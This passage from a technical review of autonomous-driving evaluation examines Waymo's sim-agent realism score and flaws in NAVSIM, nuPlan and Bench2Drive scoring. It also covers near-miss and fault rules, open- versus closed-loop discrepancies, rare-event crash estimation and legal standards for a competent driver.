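| SMART fine-tuned with CAT-K | 0.7846 |
| SMART without fine-tuning | 0.7814 |
| Every road user keeps its velocity | 0.3985 |

Lu, Zhu and Wang take the score for recorded driving from a 2024 paper, so it may come from an earlier version of the scoring formula. If it still applies, SMART-R1 scores about 94% as high as recorded driving. The differences between the learned models' scores are much smaller than the remaining gap to recorded driving.

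*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) tested SUMO, a widely used simulator whose vehicles follow explicit rules. SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while the leading learned models have up to 10 million. Rules alone can therefore reproduce much of what the benchmark measures. The scoring formula changed in 2025, so SUMO's score is not exactly comparable with scores from that year.

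Such changes can have a large effect. When Waymo corrected how it calculated collisions and road departures, the 2023 winner's score rose from 0.517 to 0.645 without any change to the model. SMART-R1's score of 0.786 in 2025 does not mean that it is more realistic than real traffic, even though recorded driving scored 0.722 under the corrected formula. Collisions and road departures have also gained weight, each rising from about 18% of the original score to 25% in 2025.

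Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists other revisions, including a new feature that measures red-light running, smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, and a more accurate vehicle shape for collision checks. *RLFTSim* (2026) recalculates older models' scores with the 2025 weights, which makes comparisons fairer, but it has to assume a perfect score for obeying red lights because earlier versions did not measure this. A true score of 0.98, typical of leading models, would lower the total by 0.001, which is more than the 0.0006 difference between the top two models in the table.

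### What the realism score rewards

Collisions and road departures make up about 61% of SMART-R1's total score, while all four motion features together make up 13%. The score therefore depends much more on avoiding accidents than on whether a car accelerates or steers like a human. For example, TrajTok uses hand-written rules, which helped it achieve the best map score among the published models. According to the SMART-R1 study, these rules also make its motion less human-like, yet its total score was only 0.0006 below SMART-R1's.

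Cornelisse tested the score by altering recorded driving that had no collisions or road departures. An exact copy of the recording scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 rollouts lowered the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single rollout barely changed the score. The scorer records only whether a road user collided in each rollout, so a brief contact counts the same as a prolonged series of crashes.

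Errors in the recordings also distort the scores. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Nearly all of the collisions must be labelling errors, since the dataset shows ordinary driving. If a recording contains a false collision, a model that never crashes gets a collision likelihood of almost zero. To show the effect, Cornelisse scored a hypothetical policy that copied every human trajectory but had all collisions and road departures deleted from its results. It scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

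*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found the same problem with a trained policy. In one scene, the recorded car appears to hit the edge of the road because of noise in the data. A policy refined with reinforcement learning avoided the edge in every rollout but scored much lower than the imitation policy it started from. The researchers reviewed scenes manually and found similar errors in about 6% of them.

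These problems matter more when developers train on the score. SMART-R1 used the realism score as the reward for reinforcement learning, between two rounds of fine-tuning by imitation. This raised its score on a small validation set from 0.7734 after the first round to 0.7746. The gain may partly reflect more human-like driving, but some of it could come from learning the quirks of the scoring formula. A model trained this way needs at least one test that was not used in its training.

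The eight-second limit misses failures that take longer to develop. Liang extended the simulations to 60 seconds and found that errors in learned simulators built up until vehicles collided, left the road or used the wrong lane, while SUMO, a rule-based simulator, remained more stable. So an imitating model can look more realistic than a rule-based one for eight seconds but less realistic after a minute.

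Scores for separate features are more informative than the total because they can help a developer see what to fix. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their self-play policy, which had a low realism score, had particularly low likelihoods for speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that SMART's lead over agents trained on rewards was clearest in its motion. The reward-trained agents' total realism scores were about the same as those of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following formula.

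### Asking people to judge

People can recognise a badly timed merge that would not show up in any histogram. The rater scores in Waymo's end-to-end dataset, described earlier, rely on this ability.

The table shows results for four policies that Yang and colleagues list. All of them build on the same pretrained vision-language model.

| Policy | Rater feedback score | ADE over 3 seconds | ADE over 5 seconds |
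|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.99 | 1.21 m | 2.74 m |
| Fast-dDrive | 7.82 | 1.25 m | 2.91 m |
| NoRD | 7.71 | 1.25 m | 2.89 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 1.35 m | 2.96 m |

Rater scores and displacement errors rank the four policies in nearly the same order; only Fast-dDrive and NoRD swap places. The ratings therefore add little information about these policies, but four similar policies are too few to show whether this holds more widely. Ratings should matter most for a policy that often makes a reasonable choice the recorded driver didn't make. The test is open-loop, so raters never judge what happens after a policy makes a mistake. Their scores also measure how much they approve of the driving rather than how closely it resembles a human's.

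Another method is to ask people which of two trajectories they prefer, as in post-training, so that they don't have to give each one a numerical score. DriveCritic uses these *pairwise preferences* to train a vision-language model to judge new trajectories without a human. Yang and colleagues describe it as a way to score policies during training or to choose among a policy's candidate plans. They also warn that preference training depends on informative pairs. If one trajectory in each pair is obviously bad, the model can pick the better one without learning how people weigh comfort against progress.

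An automated judge of this kind also needs a human baseline, which is how often people agree with each other. If two people agree on 80% of pairs, a model that agrees with one of them on 78% does about as well as another person would. The same 78% would be much less impressive if people agreed on 95%.

### Can people tell who is driving?

A driving version of the Turing test measures resemblance to human driving directly. Observers watch a clip, or passengers ride without seeing the controls, and say whether a human or a computer was driving. The tester must include real human driving, because people often mistake humans for machines. If observers label 68% of the policy's clips as human, the tester needs to compare that figure with the percentage of human clips they label as human.

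Suppose observers label 70% of the human clips as human, a difference of only two percentage points from the policy's clips. With 100 judgements of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the policy could still be much easier to recognise than the result suggests. With 1,000 judgements of each kind, the margin falls to about four points. Either margin will be wider if each observer judges many clips, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

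The choice of clips matters as much as the number. Almost any policy looks human while following a car along a straight road. Merges, unprotected turns and narrow streets reveal more, because the driver has to negotiate with other people. The viewpoint also affects what raters notice. People watching from above miss things that a passenger would feel, such as jerky acceleration, but a passenger may not notice that the car has confused the driver behind.

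Observers can also identify a policy because it drives too well. If they recognise it by its steady speed and perfect lane position, the developer may not want to change anything. Asking observers to explain their answers helps to distinguish this case from one where they noticed the policy hesitating at an empty junction.

### Do passengers want human-like driving?

In a review, Zhang and colleagues list comfort and a personalised driving style among the possible advantages of human-like decision-making. These are reasons to expect passengers to like human-like driving, but they don't show that passengers do. The argument that such driving is predictable mainly concerns other road users, whose interests can differ from the passenger's. For example, a passenger might enjoy a very gentle approach to a green light that irritates the drivers behind.

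People may also prefer a different driving style as passengers than the one they use as drivers. A driver knows when the car is about to brake and can prepare for it, but a passenger often can't, so the same deceleration can feel harsher to the passenger. A car that matches the average motorist's braking may therefore brake harder than its passengers would like.

Some developers already try to match individual preferences instead of average human driving. Yang and colleagues describe Drive My Way, which adapts a policy to a person's driving habits and spoken or written wishes. They also cover systems that use physiological signals or brain activity as feedback during training. If preferences vary enough to justify such methods, no single human-like style will suit everyone.

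A fair test of whether passengers prefer human-like driving would have the same passengers ride with a human, with a policy that closely matches human driving, and with a policy tuned to be smoother or more cautious than the average human, without knowing which is driving. Passengers should rate comfort and perceived safety before guessing who was driving, because the guess could influence the rating. Without the smoother or more cautious policy, the test could show that passengers accept human-like driving but not that they prefer it.

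### Choosing what to report

Human-like driving includes human faults, such as tailgating. These faults are useful in simulated traffic. Montali and colleagues note that some real drivers are distracted, and that removing every collision from a simulation can make the car under test look safer than it is. For the self-driving car itself, the developer has to decide which human habits to leave out, and then report those departures instead of treating them as imitation errors.

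Cornelisse recommends removing collisions and road departures from the human-likeness score and treating them as hard constraints. This also prevents a low crash rate from masking poor steering. The remaining measures work best as a small set, since each can detect something the others miss.

| Measure | Report alongside it | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement over the first two seconds | Average and minimum error | Sensible manoeuvres that the human didn't choose |
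| JS divergence for acceleration, jerk and headway | The divergence between two groups of human drivers | Rare events and the order in which things happen |
| Spread of behaviour between drivers | The same spread among humans | Faults that every simulated car shares |
| Lane changes and hard braking per hour | The number of events observed | Whether each manoeuvre was well timed |
| Blind human judgements of difficult interactions | Judgements of real human driving | Situations absent from the clips |

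To compare a policy with published models, a developer can also report Waymo's realism score, the scores for its separate features, the year of the formula used, and the score that recorded driving gets on the same scenes. All simulated results should come from closed-loop runs with any safety layer switched on.

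## Measuring safety in simulated traffic

Once the human-likeness score excludes collisions and road departures, they have to be measured separately. Developers must decide what counts as a failure, which failures to attribute to the policy, and how the surrounding traffic should behave. Each choice can change which of two policies looks safer.

### Counting failures

Bronstein and colleagues define the basic counts as follows:

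- A *collision* happens when the box that represents the ego vehicle overlaps the box around any other object.
- The car *leaves the road* when its box crosses the edge of the drivable surface on the map.
- A *route failure* happens when the car departs from the roads on its planned route. Any valid lane on those roads is acceptable, so a lane change is not a failure.

A run counts as failed if it fails at any moment, so a scrape at walking pace counts as much as a head-on crash. Reporting the speed of each impact makes the collision rate more informative. The rate also depends on how long each run lasts. A policy with a 1% chance of crashing in any ten seconds will crash in about 6% of one-minute runs. Collisions per hour or per kilometre are easier to compare between runs of different lengths.

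### Deciding who was at fault

nuPlan and NAVSIM, two benchmarks built from the same recorded driving, count only collisions that their rules classify as the ego vehicle's fault. Suppose the ego vehicle slows from 15 to 10 m/s for a pedestrian while a replayed car follows 20 metres behind at 15 m/s. The replayed car cannot brake, so it hits the ego vehicle about four seconds later. A human driver would almost certainly have slowed down. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, therefore excludes some collisions from behind, as well as some that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still.

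Excluding certain collisions from behind also hides danger. A policy that brakes hard for shadows could cause rear-end crashes on the road, but those crashes would not lower its collision score. The rule may also mislead developers about which sensors they need. In the NAVSIM tests, a planner with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, while one that added a laser scanner scored 84.0 and one with cameras all round scored 83.4. The researchers suspect that the extra sensors mattered little because the score ignores some collisions from behind.

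Counting only at-fault collisions can reverse the safety ranking of two policies. In the self-play experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, the policy trained without human data collided less often overall than SMART, an imitation-learning model, but had more at-fault collisions.

Reactive agents make fault harder to assign, because either driver may have caused the crash. Bronstein and colleagues had this difficulty in their tests. It is safer to report both total collisions and at-fault collisions, and to state the rule used to assign fault.

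NAVSIM's second version also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, so a planner can briefly enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle without penalty if the human did. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this could hide important failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

### Measuring near misses

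Two good policies may both have too few collisions to compare, so testers also measure how close the car came to colliding. One such measure is time to collision, which for one car following another is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s, ten metres behind another at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

If both cars drive at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and there is no finite time to collision, however small the gap. Testers therefore also need to measure headway to detect tailgating.

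NAVSIM scores time to collision as a pass or a fail. A run scores 0 if its time to collision drops below a limit at any step within four seconds, and 1 otherwise. A run that dips just under the limit for a moment gets the same score as one with a near miss by centimetres, so a developer learns more from the lowest value in each run than from the pass rate.

Hard braking is a count of decelerations above some limit, such as the 3 m/s² that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used in their highway study. The count is ambiguous on its own, because the policy may have noticed a hazard late or responded correctly to another driver's mistake. A separate count of the hard braking that the ego vehicle forces on others helps identify a policy that pushes its way into traffic. This second count requires reactive agents, because replayed cars do not respond to the ego vehicle.

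### Why prediction error is a poor guide to safety

Open-loop tests can mislead developers, who would like to rely on them because they are much quicker than simulation. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) showed this on nuPlan with a small network called PDM-Open. The network received only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, so it had no information about other road users. The table compares it with other planners, with all scores out of 100. The open-loop score measures closeness to the human's path over eight seconds, and the closed-loop scores measure how well the planner drives in simulation.

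| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, log replay | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (no information about traffic) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The planner with no information about traffic predicted the human's path best. PDM-Hybrid shows why such accuracy is weak evidence of safety. It uses a learned network to adjust PDM-Closed's plan, but only beyond the first two seconds. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car drove as before even though the open-loop score doubled. When the network could adjust the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

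Learned planners have improved much since then, as Diffusion Planner's results show, but open-loop and closed-loop results still conflict. Guan and colleagues give several structural reasons. Besides covariate shift and the penalty for sensible alternatives, open-loop tests typically leave out rule violations and the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that turns a plan into motion. In nuPlan, even the recorded human path scored only 94 in log replay, partly because the controller sometimes drifted off it.

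*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published results for planners tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between displacement error and the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive was −0.36. A perfect predictor would give −1, since a lower error should mean better driving. With only seven planners, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance. The planner UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score.

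NAVSIM's score is also open-loop, but it checks the planned path for collisions and road departures instead of measuring how far it is from the human's path. It predicted the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners, but the correlation was only 0.45 for its collision component and 0.83 for its progress component. The driving score depends heavily on completing the route, so a measure that predicts it well may still predict crashes poorly.

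The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision component of the eight planners but came fifth in closed-loop driving. The study attributes this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation fits poorly. Two of the planners that beat SafeDrive had lower progress scores, and the comparison uses Bench2Drive's own protocol, which leaves slow driving out of the driving score. Eight planners with different networks and sensors are too few to determine the cause.

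### Replayed and reactive traffic

Log replay makes other drivers seem reckless, because they never respond to the ego vehicle. Dauner and colleagues also describe how objects can suddenly appear in front of a policy that drives faster than the human did. This presumably happens because the recording car had not yet detected them.

Bronstein and colleagues measured how much the way traffic is simulated affects the results. They took 4,406 busy scenes and gave each policy a route that differed from the human's. They ran the scenes first in log replay, then with learned reactive agents controlling the eight road users nearest to the ego vehicle's recorded path.

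| Policy, all with a route | Collisions, log replay | Collisions, reactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 32.29% | 17.22% |
| Adversarial | 15.70% | 9.48% |
| Adversarial plus cloning | 14.09% | 7.27% |

The best policy's collision rate fell by almost half, although the policy had not changed. Its rate of leaving the road hardly changed, from 2.23% to 2.20%, which suggests that the drop in collisions came from the traffic. The ranking of the policies also stayed the same. Even at the lower rate, the best policy collided once every two and a quarter minutes, though in unusually dense traffic.

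The experiment does not prove that half of the replay collisions were artificial, because reactive agents can make the opposite error and yield too readily. The agents in nuPlan follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets each car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it tries to keep. The acceleration limit a and the exponent δ are fixed settings. If the ego vehicle cuts in and leaves the car behind a quarter of its desired gap, the last term is 16. With a at 1 m/s², and unless the simulator limits braking, the car behind brakes at 15 to 16 m/s², far harder than an ordinary car can. A policy that forces its way into traffic may therefore never crash in simulation.

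These agents also keep strictly to the centre of their lanes, and Dauner and colleagues call their behaviour unrealistically passive. In NAVSIM's second version, only vehicles react, while pedestrians still follow their recorded paths.

Such traffic can also favour particular planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, found that a planner using the Intelligent Driver Model had the highest closed-loop scores among the baselines. According to the paper, this planner may have an unfair advantage among reactive agents that follow a similar model, because its assumptions about other drivers are correct.

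An improvement is more convincing if it appears in both kinds of traffic. If a policy improves only among reactive agents, the developer should check whether the other cars are braking harder to avoid it. The real collision rate may not fall between the two simulated rates, because neither kind of traffic includes a driver who notices the ego vehicle late and overreacts.

### How closed the main benchmarks are

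Benchmarks also differ in how far the policy's actions affect what it observes next.

| Benchmark | What the policy observes after its first plan | Source of the scenes |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM version 1 | Nothing; it plans once, for four seconds | Recorded driving |
| NAVSIM version 2 | Follow-up scenes prepared before the test | Recorded driving and rendered images |
| nuPlan | Road users' exact positions as seen from its new position, without camera images | Recorded driving |
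| Bench2Drive | New camera images and traffic that reacts | CARLA, a simulator with game-engine graphics |
| HUGSIM and AlpaSim | New camera images from wherever the car has driven | Photorealistic rendering |

NAVSIM's second version is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. Cao and colleagues call it *pseudo-simulation*, and it works as follows:

1. The policy plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. The simulator carries out the plan and scores it.
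2. The policy plans again from each of about 12 rendered scenes. These start at various points around the place that the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side.
3. The scorer averages the results, giving the most weight to the scenes that start nearest to where the policy's first plan ended.
4. It multiplies this average by the score from step 1.

The method needs 13 plans per scene, while nuPlan needs 80 for the same eight seconds. Across 83 planners, its scores explained about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with about 70% for the best open-loop method. nuPlan is also a simulator, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the agreement extends to real roads. *LaWanle* (2026) points out another limit, that the policy never receives a view that its own plan produced. Small errors therefore cannot build up over many plans.

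Rendering faults seem to have little influence on the result. Cao and colleagues tested a camera-based planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on the recorded images and 61.0 on rendered versions of the same views, but only 44.2 on rendered views from the displaced positions. The unfamiliar positions evidently lowered its score more than the artificial images did.

Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes and 44 kinds of interactive scenario. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes it as the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Its drawback is limited realism. *LaWanle* excluded CARLA benchmarks such as this one because their game-engine images and few scripted scenes allow a policy to overfit to the simulator.

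Simulators that render photorealistic images in a closed loop could combine the advantages of both approaches. HUGSIM has four difficulty levels, from easy to extreme, and *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports route completion and an overall driving score for each. Yang and colleagues describe AlpaSim as a way to run closed-loop tests on realistic sensor data. According to *LaWanle*, benchmarks based on reconstructed scenes mostly report totals for whole routes, which makes it hard to tell which manoeuvre went wrong.

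### When the more dangerous policy scores higher

Most of these benchmarks combine safety with other goals in one number. NAVSIM's first version calculates

score = collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. An at-fault collision with a road user sets the collision term to 0, so the scene scores 0. Hitting a static object sets the collision term to 0.5, and leaving the drivable area sets the drivable-area term to 0. The benchmark score is the average over all scenes.

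Consider two policies that always stay on the road and get perfect scores for comfort. They also get perfect scores for time to collision in every scene without a collision. Policy A scores 0.80 on progress but crashes into another road user in 1% of scenes. Policy B scores 0.75 on progress and never crashes.

- Policy A scores 0.99 × (5 × 0.80 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.908.
- Policy B scores 1.00 × (5 × 0.75 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.896.

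The policy that crashes ranks higher. Each scene lasts four seconds, so its crash rate amounts to about one collision every seven minutes. It would still rank higher at any crash rate below about 2.3% of scenes, or one collision every three minutes.

The progress term compares the distance driven with the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with exact knowledge of the scene, could cover without crashing. Careful human driving therefore loses points whenever PDM-Closed would have gone further. The scoring formula is named after PDM-Closed, which also uses it to choose its own plans.

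Closed-loop scores can reward dangerous driving too. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits one vehicle and finishes the route therefore scores 60, more than the 40 given to a car that stops safely at an obstacle 40% of the way along.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, demonstrated this in a corridor that two parked cars had made too narrow to pass. An agent that pushed through and made contact averaged 52.2, while agents that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. They propose a measure called *decision accuracy*, which gives credit for passing cleanly when there is room and for stopping when there is not. Among the seven agents they tested, those that reliably stopped at the blocked corridor still rarely waited for a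 gap in oncoming traffic, a weakness that a single score would hide.

### Top scores and saturation

The table gives the highest scores in the July 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues and in the studies described earlier. The NAVSIM version 1 row leaves out Xiaomi's teacher policy, which receives exact information about the scene.

| Benchmark | Highest score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, standard scenes in log replay | 95.54 (Xiaomi's teacher) | 93.53 for the recorded human path |
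| NAVSIM version 1 | 94.9 (EvaDrive) | 94.8 for the human driver |
| NAVSIM version 2, hard scenes | 59.4 (TerraTransfer++) | 56.6 for PDM-Closed |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 89.72 (TakeVLA) | No human score given |
| HUGSIM | 38.5 (self-play planner of Rowe and colleagues) | No human score given |

Yang and colleagues warn that NAVSIM scores have become too similar to separate real progress from chance. Their survey lists version 1 scores for 21 policies, and 19 of these lie between 88.7 and 91.7. Only two of the policies, EponaV2 and SpanVLA, also have scores on the hard scenes. They score 52.0 and 40.1 there, though they are almost level on version 1, at 90.4 and 90.3.

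Part of the drop from about 90 to 40 or 50 comes from multiplying two scores (0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49), so it does not mean that the policies fail in half of the hard scenes. The camera-based planner from the rendering test, for example, scored 83.8 on version 1 and 62.3 on the recorded part of the hard scenes, but only 25.1 once its second-stage scores were included.

A saturated total score can also hide large differences in safety. On the collision component, UniAD scored 97.8 out of 100 and SafeDrive scored 99.5. The gap is only 1.7 points, but UniAD lost more than four times as many points to collisions (2.2 versus 0.5).

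Human scores are an imperfect upper limit for judging policies. NAVSIM excludes scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and heading. It also excludes scenes in which the human driver scored below 80, partly to remove labelling errors. This filtering raised the human average from 91 to 95. A policy that scores 95 has therefore matched the human average on scenes chosen partly because the recorded driver did well in them.

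High NAVSIM scores do not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM version 1 score in the survey but scores only 64.96 on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. AutoVLA scores 89.1 on NAVSIM version 1, almost six points lower than EvaDrive, but 78.84 on Bench2Drive.

Scores labelled "NAVSIM v2" can come from different tests. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) lists scores of up to 89.9 for planners and 97.9 for the human driver, calculated with version 2's formula on version 1's scenes, without the follow-up scenes that make version 2 harder. Cao and colleagues discourage this practice. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports two total scores under version 2 for its planners, because the original scoring code did not apply the exemption for violations that the human driver also committed.

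### What to report

- **Component scores and raw counts.** Give collisions, road departures, route failures and progress separately. Readers cannot work out the total from the averages, because NAVSIM multiplies the terms within each scene before averaging, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) explains. For example, multiplying the average components of a planner called DrivoR gives 92.5, but its actual score is 93.7.
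- **The fault rule.** State which collisions the score leaves out, and give the rate with them included.
- **The traffic model.** Say which road users react and what rules or model they follow. If possible, give results for both log replay and reactive agents.
- **Repeated seeds.** Train the policy several times from different random starting points. Three such runs of one NAVSIM planner scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, a wider spread than the gap between many published methods. On Bench2Drive, repeated tests of the same model can differ by about 5 points.
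- **Confidence intervals.** If a policy succeeds on 74% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points in either direction. Even with no collisions in 220 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. To compare two policies, test both on the same scenes and give an interval for the difference, as *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) does.
- **The exact version of the test.** Name the set of scenes, the scoring code and any optional penalties. A planner called Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 on Bench2Drive's routes under CARLA's rules, which penalise slow driving, and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own, which also allow more time. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive reports speed as a separate efficiency measure, so that figure belongs next to the driving score.

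## Testing dangerous situations against a model of a competent driver

Benchmarks built from ordinary driving contain few emergencies, and a crash in simulation doesn't show whether anyone could have prevented it. If a van runs a red light at 80 km/h, it may hit even an excellent driver. Developers therefore test policies on dangerous scenes separately, in three steps:

1. Obtain scenes in which another road user does something that could cause a crash.
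2. Run the policy from the start of each scene and record whether it collides, and at what speed.
3. Work out what a competent human driver could have achieved in the same scene, and compare the two.

The choice of test scenes can decide the result of comparing a policy with a human driver. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, one behind the other, and the front car brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake equally hard, the rear car avoids a collision only if the gap is longer than the distance it covers before it starts to brake. A policy that starts braking after 0.2 seconds needs 5 metres, and a human who takes a full second needs 25 metres. Both crash at gaps under 5 metres and neither crashes at gaps over 25 metres, but a tester who uses only gaps in between will find that the policy never crashes and the human always does.

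### Where dangerous scenes come from

Reconstructed crashes are the most obviously realistic source of dangerous situations. The tester rebuilds the vehicles' movements from a real crash and puts the policy in place of one of the drivers. But serious crashes are rare in any one area, and the tester has to estimate some of what happened in the last few seconds.

Developers can find many more potentially dangerous scenes in their own logs, where the human driver usually avoided a collision or close call. At Waymo, Bronstein and colleagues trained a classifier to find these scenes. They simulated a planner on 145,000 logged trajectories. Human reviewers screened out the artificial collisions that log replay produces and judged that about 5,600 of the trajectories (3.9%) contained a realistic collision or close call. The classifier learned to recognise the moments around these realistic events,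 then scored new scenes by how likely they were to produce one.

About 3% of the segments in the main test fell into the hardest group. Even the recorded expert had a lower success rate there, so the classifier probably found scenes that are hard for people too. But the classifier learned from one planner's failures, and a different policy may fail in scenes the classifier rates as easy. Testing on a random sample of scenes is a useful way to check for such failures.

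Developers can also generate dangerous scenes. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on nuPlan traffic and used guidance to steer one vehicle into conflict with the ego vehicle. For conflicts at junctions, aiming at the ego vehicle's current position often produced abrupt crashes that left the planner no chance to react, so they aimed at where they expected it to be a moment later.

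They then tested Diffusion Planner and their own version of it, which used a different network, in 25 scenes where another vehicle cut in and braked.

| Planner | Score, normal traffic | Score, aggressive vehicle | At-fault collisions, normal traffic | At-fault collisions, aggressive vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 80.49 | 67.29 | 4% | 23% |
| Modified version | 84.65 | 53.96 | 4% | 26% |

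The modified version scored higher in normal traffic but lost more than twice as many points when the aggressive vehicle appeared. The two planners' collision rates differ by less than one scene, which is too little to show which is safer. Pal and colleagues also observed that both planners only braked and never tried to steer around the danger. They chose the 25 scenes by hand from 1,118, using criteria set in advance, and say they can't rule out selection bias. The experiment has no human reference, so it doesn't show how many collisions a competent driver would have avoided.

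A less targeted method is to fill the simulation with worse drivers. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) sorted recorded drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious groups by their headway and time to collision, then trained a separate policy for each group. A tester can make traffic more dangerous by adding more aggressive drivers. However, the simulated drivers collided in 6.91% of cases in a generalisation test. If their own mistakes caused these collisions, some of the danger they create won't resemble anything human drivers do.

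Implausible scenes mislead developers. They can cause crashes that no driver could have avoided, which are not evidence against the policy, and retraining on them can make the policy overcautious, as can training on archives of near-accidents. Pal and colleagues checked their aggressive vehicle by comparing its speed, acceleration and jerk with those of normal traffic. This comparison can reveal physically strange motion, but it may miss a driver who repeatedly cuts in and brakes with ordinary accelerations.

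### Estimating the probability of a crash

Generated scenes can show that a policy fails, but not how often it would fail on the road. *Rare-event sampling* makes dangerous behaviour more common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of scene x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. After N runs,

estimated crash probability = (1/N) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all runs that end in a crash

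Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 0.1% of ordinary runs, and the policy crashes in 20% of those runs and in no others. Its true crash probability is then 0.0002 per run. The table compares 10,000 ordinary runs with 10,000 in which the tester makes the car ahead brake hard half the time.

| | Ordinary simulation | Altered simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with hard braking | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected crashes | 2 | 1,000 |
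| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 |
| Estimated crash probability | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Typical error in the estimate | 71% | 3% |

The altered simulation estimates the crash probability much more precisely, but it assumes that drivers brake hard in 0.1% of runs. If the real figure is 0.4%, the real crash probability is four times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

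*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a simulated highway with five other vehicles, driven by GAIL models trained on the NGSIM recordings. A search algorithm gradually changed those vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles to produce more runs with a very short time to collision. The changes boxed in the ego vehicle and made the cars behind it 20% faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as common.

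The method did not always reduce the amount of simulation needed. For the rarest events in the first experiment, 100,000 ordinary runs gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14, and 100,000 altered runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9. But finding the altered distribution had already taken 500,000 runs, and using those for ordinary simulation would have given a more precise estimate. The method did better with a camera-based policy, where a search of 20,000 runs reduced the standard error from 46 to 18 per million, with 50,000 runs for each estimate.

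O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method is most useful when the traffic model is accurate, although it can find dangerous scenes even when the model is wrong. It is hard to model extreme driving accurately, which is what matters here, because the NGSIM recordings are far too short to show how often it happens.

### What the law expects of a driver

These methods of finding scenes don't define "competent". Two British Acts set standards based on a careful and competent driver, but neither specifies a reaction time or a braking rate. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving cars. These must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to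 be safer with these vehicles than without them.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives more specific guidance. For vehicles that cut in, it models a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 25 m/s, the car travels about 29 metres in that time. The driver then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The modelled driver never swerves, so the comparison covers only collisions that braking can prevent.

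*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of safety target that the international standard ISO 34502 offers developers. One is an upper limit on how often the system behaves dangerously. The other requires the system to prevent any accident that a modelled "competent and careful human driver" would prevent. A system can stay under the limit despite one terrible type of failure, and comparing it with the modelled driver scene by scene doesn't measure how much danger remains overall.

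### Waymo's attentive driver

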